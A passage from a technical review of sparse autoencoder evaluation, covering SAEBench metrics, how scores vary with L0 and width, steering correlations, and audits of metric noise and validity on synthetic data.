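With Gemma 2 2B as the language model, the accuracy was 0.927 for patches from DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA (another vision model that learned without labels) and 0.201 for CLIP. In one example, a latent for "cat" activated on CLIP patches far from the cat. The SAEs were the same in every case, so the differences must come from the vision models and the layers that convert their patches. CLIP's accuracy improved with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's. The score depends only on the patch where the latent activates most strongly, so a latent can count as correct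 without activating on the rest of the object. Large objects are also easier, because a randomly chosen patch has a 50% chance of falling inside a box that covers half of the image.

The network under study affects other scores too. For *ViSAEBench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five vision networks of the same basic design and compared them on seven metrics. The choice of network explained over 90 percent of the variance on three metrics and over 60 percent on five. The SAE's settings mattered more than the network only for reconstruction error. One of the networks was a Masked Autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Whatever their settings, the SAEs trained on it had latents with no more spatial structure than chance would produce, while the other four networks all gave strongly structured latents.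 A poor spatial score may therefore be due mainly to the network rather than the SAE.

Gohil and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of −0.70 between reconstruction error and "downstream task preservation", and conclude that error alone cannot be used to compare vision SAEs. Whether the correlation supports that conclusion depends on how they score preservation, which the abstract doesn't explain. If a higher score means better preservation, lower error usually goes with better preservation, and error would be a fairly good guide. If the score measures lost performance, lower error usually goes with a greater loss, which fits their statement that the two measures "diverge".

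If the correlation compares only the five networks, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 23 percent of the time. It is safer not to base any argument on this correlation.

They also found that monosemanticity, the consistency of what activates a latent, did not predict how well SAEs supported fine-grained classification. This dissociation is easier to interpret than the other one, because a latent that fires consistently on birds may not help tell one species from another.

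*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives a clearer example of reconstruction failing to track a location-based score. SAEs for two vision networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, reconstructed almost equally well (R² of 0.7147 and 0.7152) but differed by 5.7 points in localizability, the study's measure of how interpretable the latents are to people. The gap may again reflect differences between the networks.

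*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing SAEs of the same width and sparsity on the same network, DINOv2. It tests ordinary SAEs against SPATIAL-SAE, a variant for images, on the labelled regions of ADE20K. With the TopK sparsity rule, SPATIAL-SAE had a normalised F1 score of 65.4 for matching these regions, compared with 57.5 for the ordinary SAE. It also scored 25.9 for the coherence of the active regions, compared with 15.5. SPATIAL-SAE scored higher on both measures with the three other sparsity rules as well.

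The ordinary SAEs nevertheless reconstructed better, with an R² that was 0.11 higher for coarse patterns in the image and 0.37 higher for fine detail. Choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore have meant picking the ones whose latents matched the labelled regions less well. This is the most direct evidence here against using the sparsity-fidelity curve to judge grounding, although it comes from one network and one collection of images.

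### Events in a robot's movements

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use events in those movements as the reference. They first reduce the path of the robot's gripper to the fewest points that still follow it closely when joined by straight lines. They then group points from repeated attempts at the same task by how similar they are in camera image, robot state and time. A group might correspond to grasping a bowl or letting it go.

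A latent gets a high score if its activity around these points resembles a spike, a step up or a step down. The calculation first subtracts the average activity, so a latent that is always strongly active scores zero. The events come only from the robot's behaviour, so the SAE does not influence the reference. The method misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

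Jin and colleagues tested whether the best-matching latents mattered by ablating them one at a time while the OpenVLA policy performed simulated tasks. Without ablation, the policy succeeded 68.0 percent of the time.

| How they chose the five latents | Average success after ablation |
|---|---|
| Best match to events | 48.8% |
| Highest average activity near events | 63.8% |
| Highest average activity overall | 63.5% |
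| Random active latents | 68.7% |

In this policy, a latent's match to events predicted its importance much better than strong activity did. Matching had no such advantage in a second policy, π0.5. Ablating single latents in the part of π0.5 that processes images and language hardly changed success. In the part that produces actions, ablating the top latents from each of the three scoring methods reduced success to nearly zero at most layers.

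Even in OpenVLA, latents that matched events in one task were not specific to that task. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues chose latents for events in one task and ablated them in that task and in another. Success fell by 17.8 points in the first task and 17.3 in the second. The researchers suggest that such latents contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

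Jin and colleagues do not relate these results to sparsity. Every SAE had a target of 64 active latents, and they did not compare sparsity levels. But their check of the SAEs shows how much can vary when L0 is nearly constant. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the policy run.

| Policy and layer | L0 | Explained variance | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
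|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 63.4 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 63.8 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 action part, layer 17 | 63.9 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The SAE with the highest explained variance made the policy fail every time, while the one with the lowest did no measurable harm. The two SAEs come from different layers and policies, so these results don't show which is better. Jin and colleagues point out that OpenVLA chooses each action from a fixed set of values. A small error in an early layer can change the choice, and such errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5 produces continuous movements and tolerates small errors better.

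### Features planted in synthetic data

Labels cover only the concepts people thought to annotate, and an SAE may have learned real features that nobody has labelled. Synthetic data avoid this problem because researchers choose every feature. SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark, has 16,384 known features, whereas the toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* had 50 or fewer. Each SynthSAEBench input contains 34 features on average, so the benchmark's true L0 is 34.

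The benchmark scores directions and firing separately. To compare directions, an evaluator pairs latents with features and measures the cosine similarity of each pair. To compare firing, the evaluator treats the presence of a feature as a label and calculates the latent's precision, recall and F1.

An SAE can score well on cosine similarity and badly on F1. On average, 34 of the 16,384 features are present on each input, so the average feature is present on 0.2 percent of inputs. If a latent points in exactly the right direction and fires on every input that contains such a feature, but fires on 1 percent of all inputs, its cosine similarity and recall are both 1. Its precision is only 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Some latents in Bal's toy model had the opposite problem. They pointed in nearly the right direction but never fired for their feature.

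On SynthSAEBench, the architecture with the best reconstruction was not the best at recovering the planted features. Missing or mistaken labels cannot explain this result, since the evaluator knows all the features. The result extends a similar finding from *Sparse but Wrong* to a much larger set of features. As with the toy models, the architecture that best recovers synthetic features may not be the best at recovering a real model's features.

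### Evidence that sparsity helps

Pach, Karthik and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). They found that SAEs made individual units of models such as CLIP much more monosemantic, and that sparsity and a wide code influenced this most. They also built a benchmark from a large user study to check that their evaluation agrees with human perception.

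Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight for images that activate it strongly. Suppose a latent has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images. A separate vision model rates the first two images as 0.9 similar and each of the other pairs as 0.3 similar. If the weight of a pair is the product of its two activations, the score is

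(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6

This result does connect sparsity with one part of grounding quality, because a latent that responds to similar images is easier to match to a concept than one that responds to unrelated images. But the score resembles precision without recall, so a latent that fires only on a handful of almost identical photographs of one dog would score very highly even though it misses every other dog. Making a code sparser could therefore raise the score only because each latent fires on fewer, more similar images. The k-means clusters for DINOv3 had the same weakness, with consistent contents but very low coverage of the labelled classes.

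The score also depends on which model measures similarity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines SAEs for two video-processing networks, all with an L0 of exactly 64. One network's latents appeared more monosemantic when each network measured similarity for its own latents, but both networks scored about 0.68 when CLIP measured it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that researchers differ on this choice, and that some use a different vision model from the one their SAEs explain.

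The video result compares networks at a single L0, so it does not refute the finding about sparsity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* still accepts the score for comparing SAEs on the same network, where any bias from the similarity measure stays constant. Sanity checks by Klotz and colleagues reveal a more serious problem. When they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, the average score over all latents hardly changed, whereas the scores for matching labels dropped clearly. As they acknowledge, the score was meant for single latents, not for averages over a whole SAE. It may therefore still help find consistent latents, but a higher average is weak evidence that an SAE has learned more concepts.

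### Known biology and causal knowledge

Biologists have built references over decades, such as lists of genes that take part in the same process. Researchers have used these references to interpret SAEs for models trained on gene activity in single cells. An atlas of the latents in such models shows that latents can match known biology, but that a match does not establish that the models have learned which genes control which.

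Genes involved in the same process are often active in the same cells. A latent that tracks this shared activity will match the experts' list of genes in that process, whether or not the model represents any gene as the cause of another's activity. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C. A latent that fires when all three are active matches the process perfectly, but it would match equally well if B controlled A and C, or if a fourth gene controlled all three. To distinguish these cases, researchers need data from cells with gene A switched off, so they can check whether the latents for its targets respond and those for unrelated genes don't.

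## How causal and grounding scores change with L0

Most scores for causal and grounding quality change with L0. Some improve when more latents are active, some improve when fewer are, and a few are best in between. Researchers therefore need to know an SAE's L0 to interpret its other scores, but they can't use L0 to decide which SAE is better.

### The SAEs in SAEBench

The main evidence comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. P-anneal starts with the L1 penalty and gradually moves to one closer to a count of active latents. They trained each architecture at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Architectures that control sparsity through a penalty don't hit these targets exactly, and the actual L0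 values ranged up to about 1,000.

The SAEs cover one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. All of them were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so training data can't explain differences in their scores.

SAEBench's eight metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning. Unlearning tests whether an SAE can help remove knowledge from a model. The evaluator finds latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The test uses only questions the model could answer beforehand. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while staying above 99 percent on unrelated ones.

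### Each metric at low and high L0

The table gives the trends that Karvonen and colleagues describe, mainly for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

| Metric | What it measures | Change with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Improves as L0 rises |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a latent fires | Often better at low L0 |
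| Absorption | Whether specific latents replace a general one | Less absorption as L0 rises |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent identifies a labelled concept | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute and no others | Generally improves as L0 rises, with high scores above 400 |
| TPP | Whether ablation affects only one class's probe | Improves as L0 rises, with the clearest preference for values above 400 |
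| SCR | Whether ablation removes a spurious correlation | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
| Unlearning | Whether an edit removes one area of knowledge | No general trend described |

A low L0 is not a sign of quality, because only automated interpretability scores tend to improve as L0 falls. Scores on RAVEL, a direct test of causal effects, get worse.

Karvonen and colleagues did not expect RAVEL and TPP to favour such a high L0. They suggest that when few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts, which makes it harder to change one concept alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar mixing in toy models whose L0 was too low. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because SCR also ablates latents and does not favour a high L0.

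RAVEL may also favour a high L0 because it does not correct for the SAE's reconstruction error. In SCR and TPP, the evaluator normally adds this error back after the edit, so that only the chosen latents change. Karvonen and colleagues did not do this in RAVEL because it lowered the scores. A sparser SAE usually reconstructs less accurately, so reconstruction error, as well as mixed latents, may lower its RAVEL score.

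The evidence for a peak in sparse probing is fairly weak. Probing scores vary little across architectures, widths and sparsity levels, although every SAE clearly beats a classifier that reads a single coordinate of the original activation. The peak also has an exception, since the best scores with one latent came from the widest ReLU SAEs at an L0 above 200.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise, based on a judgement about how much each metric matters rather than a measured optimum. They argue against combining the metrics into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Someone who only wants to edit single attributes might do better with an L0 above 400, while someone who wants latents that are easy to describe might prefer a lower L0.

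Some causal measures depend little on L0. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. They identified the latents active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first. They ablated these shared latents during the direct answer and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

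Wang and colleagues compared two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with L0s of 105 and 46. The falls in probability under the two SAEs had a correlation above 0.8, so both mostly picked out the same examples. In layers 15 to 20, the falls were slightly smaller with the sparser SAE. L0 affected the overlap between the two sets of active latents more.

The ablation removes all the shared latents together, so the way the SAE divides information among them probably matters little, whereas RAVEL scores depend directly on that division. The comparison also covers only two values of L0, both well below the values above 400 at which RAVEL and TPP scores are highest.

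### L0 as a confounder

A confounder is a variable that affects the outcome and also differs between the things under comparison. L0 can easily play this role when researchers compare SAE designs. Suppose two designs, A and B, get the following scores on a causal test:

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Design B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Design B scores 0.10 higher at every L0. But if one team publishes an SAE of design A with an L0 of 160 and another publishes one of design B with an L0 of 40, both score 0.70 and the designs look equally good. If the second team had chosen a lower L0, design B would probably have looked worse than design A.

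The same table shows that L0 can correlate strongly with the score without being a good measure of quality. The Spearman correlation between them is +1 within each design and about 0.61 across all six SAEs. But L0 can't distinguish the two designs, because both were tested at the same three L0 values. The correlation is also positive, so a researcher who chose the sparsest SAE of each design would get the one with the lowest score.

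A correlation near zero can be just as misleading. If a design scores 0.70, 0.73, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70 as its L0 rises from 20 to 320, the correlation is exactly zero, even though L0 determines the score. Averaging several metrics doesn't help, because a metric that rises with L0 can cancel out one that falls.

Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their metrics correlate strongly with sparsity. They recommend training each new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable SAEs of existing designs. If the new design scores higher at the same L0, sparsity can't explain the improvement. Training several SAEs per design also makes it easier to tell a real improvement from noise.

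### Rankings that change with the metric

At an L0 below 100, the SAEBench architectures have a clear order on the sparsity-fidelity curve. From best to worst, they are BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most differences shrink, and only P-anneal and ReLU remain clearly behind.

Matryoshka is fifth in this order, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 it does best on most of the other metrics, including absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The published paper also ranks it first on sparse probing, while a March 2025 summary by Karvonen and colleagues describes it as only near the best on that metric. Karvonen and colleagues put its advantage on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40 percent. Anyone who chose an SAE from the sparsity-fidelity curve would have passed over Matryoshka, even though it separates concepts best.

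Whether P-anneal or Gated SAEs perform better also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs recover more of the model's loss, but P-anneal SAEs consistently have less absorption. A researcher therefore can't choose between them using a reconstruction score alone.

The curve sometimes ranks designs correctly. ReLU SAEs come last on it and also do worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, although they do well in sparse probing. But it is hard to see any practical benefit from the differences among designs at the top of the curve. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal were all mainly attempts to improve reconstruction, and in the March 2025 summary Karvonen and colleagues report that they are often difficult to tell apart on the SAEBench metrics. Either better reconstruction brought little improvement in the other properties, or the metrics are too noisy to detect it.

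Even on a single metric, the ranking of SAE designs can depend on L0. Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead above an L0 of 200, so a researcher who compared the designs only at an L0 of 300 might reasonably conclude that nesting the dictionaries brings no benefit.

Like L0, the training method can confound comparisons between SAEs. In an early version of SAEBench from December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than the others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the earlier SAEs had many dead latents, which made absorption look lower than it was.

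### Wider SAEs

Scores also change with the number of latents, even when L0 stays in the same range. Karvonen and colleagues averaged each architecture's scores over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, then compared these averages across the three widths.

| Metric | From about 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Generally improves for every architecture |
| Automated interpretability | Generally improves for every architecture |
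| Absorption | Gets worse for every architecture, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| SCR | Gets worse for most architectures, but generally improves for Matryoshka |

A wide SAE can therefore have latents that are easier to describe but harder to use for removing a concept. Karvonen and colleagues think the main cause is splitting, which increases with width. Splitting produces specific latents that are easy to describe, but no small group of them covers the whole concept. This probably affects Matryoshka SAEs less because their nested dictionaries preserve some general latents.

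Another possible reason SCR falls with width is that the test usually ablates 20 latents, which is a much smaller share of 65,000 than of 4,000. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by ablating between 5 and 500 latents in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most architectures still did worse at the larger width, but Matryoshka SAEs, which had the highest scores, and ReLU SAEs, which had the lowest, both improved.

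SAEs of every width were also trained on the same amount of data. For SAEs with about 16,000 latents, many metrics reached most of their final level within the first 50 million tokens, but wider SAEs may need longer, so some of their disadvantage could come from too little training.

Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated SAEs at larger scales, using Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Sparse probing scores were higher in later layers, and unlearning scores were close to zero in the last layer tested, whatever the width.

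### The smaller Pythia model

Reconstruction results for Pythia-160M are similar to those for Gemma 2 2B, but the patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differ substantially. In particular, Matryoshka SAEs lose their advantage on SCR.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model. The four metrics use concepts such as spelling, professions and gender, which a small model probably represents less well, and an SAE can't separate two concepts that the model barely distinguishes. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it directly. If it is right, the metrics partly measure the model. They base their main conclusions on Gemma 2 2B because it is closer to models people use in practice, so the trends in the L0 table come largely from one layer of one model.

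Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model scored higher on most metrics, especially sparse probing and SCR, but those for the random model scored higher on TPP. TPP measures changes in the accuracy of probes, and probes on the random model are much less accurate to begin with. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise against comparing TPP scores between models.

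### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

People often prefer a low L0 because sparse codes are easier to interpret. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (ICLR 2026) examines whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. It mainly compares interpretability, not L0, with steering performance.

The researchers trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, one for every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 9B), five architectures (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) and six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820). They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test.

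For steering, they used the procedure of AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, all with descriptions such as "terms related to gravitational lensing". They then steered with each latent while the model responded to ten ordinary instructions. Five instructions served to choose the best of six steering strengths, and the other five provided the score. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it included the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

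3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A latent that makes the model repeat one word endlessly can therefore score zero even though it strongly affects the output.

The researchers compared the two scores with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the number of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

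The relationship was weaker among SAEs with about the same L0. The average τ within the six sparsity levels was 0.165, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. This is what one would expect if L0 influenced both scores and so produced part of the overall correlation, although the groups are too small to be sure. The sparsity levels also differed from one another:

| L0 | τ for all sampled latents | τ after selecting latents |
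|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Before selection, interpretability correlated moderately with steering at an L0 of 50 and weakly or not at all at 520 and 820. Each row of the table uses only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly different from zero (p = 0.003). The correlation also varied by architecture, with τ between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the architectures but −0.20 for Gated SAEs.

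Some positive correlation may come from the method itself, because both tests use the same description of each latent. A wrong description predicts the latent's activity poorly and also gives the judge the wrong concept to look for in the steered text.

The researchers also ran six of SAEBench's metrics on these SAEs, which partly checks the trends in L0. Automated interpretability was again best at low L0, and loss recovered again improved as L0 rose. RAVEL scores improved with L0 on Gemma 2 2B, but on Qwen2.5-3B they were all close to 0.5, roughly the score of an edit that transfers everything or nothing. The researchers describe less absorption in sparser codes, which seems to conflict with SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues describe more. Both papers plot this trend without giving a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how serious the conflict is.

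### Selecting latents by their effect on token confidence

The average steering scores were 0.13 to 0.17 out of a possible 2, so most latents steer the model poorly. The researchers suspected that these latents might obscure a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering, so they selected latents by the change in token confidence. In their main experiments, token confidence is the negative log probability of the most likely next token.

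They gave the model the words "From my experience," and amplified one latent at a time by a factor of ten. For example, if the probability of the most likely token falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the measure rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. For each SAE, they tried several subsets of the latents that caused a large change in either direction and kept the subset that steered best. They compared this with an earlier selection method, the output score, which measures how much amplifying a latent promotes the tokens most closely associated with it.

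| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Token confidence gave the best results on all three models. Its scores in the table are about 30 percent higher on average than those for the output score. The abstract reports an improvement of 52.52 percent, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' average gains over no selection. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the researchers chose the best subset by its steering score.

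After selection, the τ between interpretability and final steering score fell from 0.298 to 0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. TopK SAEs were an exception, with a τ of 0.47. The October 2025 preprint of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives −0.07 instead of 0.08, but that figure compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection.

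The researchers' comparison shows that an SAE's average interpretability does little to predict how well its best latents steer. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. The interpretability score is still an average over randomly sampled latents, while the new steering score comes from a selected few, so the latents that steer best could still be easy to interpret.

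## How reliable the replacement metrics are

RAVEL, sparse probing and the other SAEBench metrics test properties that L0 doesn't measure, but they are proxy metrics too. In May 2026, Chanin checked whether they meet basic requirements, such as giving an SAE nearly the same score when it is evaluated twice. The audit covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses a single fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

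### Random variation in the scores

Evaluations involve random choices, such as which latents to describe, so the same SAE can get different scores on different runs. Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, so all the variation in its scores is noise.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
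|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
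| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who evaluates two SAEs once each. If a single score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two scores has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.77σ, in only 5 percent of comparisons. But Chanin has only an estimate, s, from five runs. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, so the minimum reliable difference is

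2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

For TPP with 50 ablated latents, the minimum reliable difference between two SAEs is almost as large as the average score. With 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues focus on, it is larger than the average score, at 0.063 compared with 0.045. One SAE could therefore score twice as high as another without the difference being reliable.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of its cause and isolation scores. Each varies by nearly 0.02 between runs, but their average varies by only 0.001. If they varied independently, the average would vary by about 0.013. Runs with higher cause scores must therefore have lower isolation scores, probably because the learned mask transfers more latents in some runs than in others. This makes the average stable enough for comparing SAEs, unlike the cause score alone.

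Evaluating each SAE several times lowers the threshold. With S evaluations per SAE, the threshold is t × s√(2/S), where t comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is about 2.3s for three evaluations and 1.5s for five. (Chanin's appendix gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its formula.) The noise differs between SAEs by up to a factor of two, so the thresholds in the table are only a rough guide for other SAEs.

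### Scores that get worse with training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 50 and 100. Each was trained for 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated at regular checkpoints. Reconstruction, both versions of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all improved during training, but TPP and SCR often fell. The table gives their average change per billion tokens for the SAEs with k = 50.

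| Metric and SAE | 10 latents ablated | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

A fall of 0.065 per billion tokens adds up to about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens Chanin used for the estimate. That is three times the minimum reliable difference for SCR with 10 latents.

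A score that falls during training is a warning sign because an SAE starts out random. If almost every other score improves, researchers who choose SAEs by the falling score will favour those that have learned least. The fall doesn't prove that the metric is bad, because training could really make one property worse. For example, a BatchTopK SAE might develop more absorption as it trains, so that ablating 10 latents removes less of a concept, while a Matryoshka SAE would resist this. The SCR results for 10 and 20 latents fit that explanation, but it works less well for ablations of 50 or more latents, where TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs.

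### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers often want to compare SAEs that differ in only one detail. Chanin tested such a comparison with four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they trained at each step. Each version had three training runs with different random seeds. For each metric, Chanin divided the variation in scores into differences between versions, between training runs of the same version, and between checkpoints of the same run.

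In simulations with pure noise, the share due to the version exceeded 20 percent in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the audit, only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20 percent. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and one is the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

| Metric | Version | Training run | Checkpoint |
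|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

If someone trained each version once and compared them using the older form of sparse probing, the differences in score would mostly reflect the random seed. For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner, compared with about 13 expected if winners were chosen at random.

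The low shares don't prove that the metrics are insensitive, because the four versions might be about equally good in most respects, and then even a perfect metric would show little difference. The checkpoint share also includes real improvement during training, which makes the version's share look smaller. Still, a small difference between single training runs is weak evidence that one design is better. The metrics also agreed with each other much less on the four similar versions, where their average rank correlation was 0.08, than on the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the previous test, where it was 0.44.

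### Scores for SAEs of known quality

A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with planted features, using five architectures at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Chanin then rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR with planted features in place of labelled concepts. In a probing task, for example, the probe predicts whether a particular planted feature is present. Automated interpretability requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model, so Chanin could not test them this way.

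The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and the average cosine similarity of the latents to the planted features. TPP and SCR ablate 10, 100 or 500 latents, and sparse probing uses classifiers with 1, 4 or 16 latents.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
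| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did well on a control in which Chanin repeated the tests with rarer features that the SAEs were too narrow to learn. A good metric should not reward an SAE for these features, and the correlations for probing were low, between 0.01 and 0.23. TPP with 10 latents did poorly, with a correlation of 0.42 for the features that the SAEs could not learn and about zero for those they could.

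SCR goes from a fairly good measure to a misleading one as the number of ablated latents rises. The correlation of −0.64 with 500 ablated latents may overstate the problem for larger SAEs, because 500 is 12 percent of the 4,096 latents in these SAEs but less than 1 percent of 65,000. If only a few latents carry the unwanted feature, most of the 500 ablations remove other information, including some that the probe needs. But the correlation is already −0.31 with 50 latents, about 1 percent of the SAE. It is still positive with 20, the setting used for most of the SAEBench results.

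Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the planted features. It scored lower on SCR with 10 latents than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so choosing the SAE with the highest score would miss the perfect one, even though the correlation is good at this setting. Across variants of the synthetic data, this metric's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin treats this as a serious failure, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for a dependable rank correlation.

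Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is stronger. With few latents, TPP scores are mostly noise and unrelated to SAE quality, and with many latents, they fall during training. SCR with 10 or 20 latents gives some information about quality, but not enough to choose between good SAEs.

As L0 rose in the synthetic SAEs, the latents' directions matched the planted features equally well or slightly better. But the F1 score for how well the latents' firing matched the features' fell steadily in four of the five architectures, and in Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. So the best L0 depends on which aspect of quality researchers measure, even when they know every feature.

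### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks whether SAEs can get good scores without learning meaningful latents. It compares fully trained SAEs with three baselines that keep part of the SAE at or near its random starting values:

- In the Frozen Decoder, every latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
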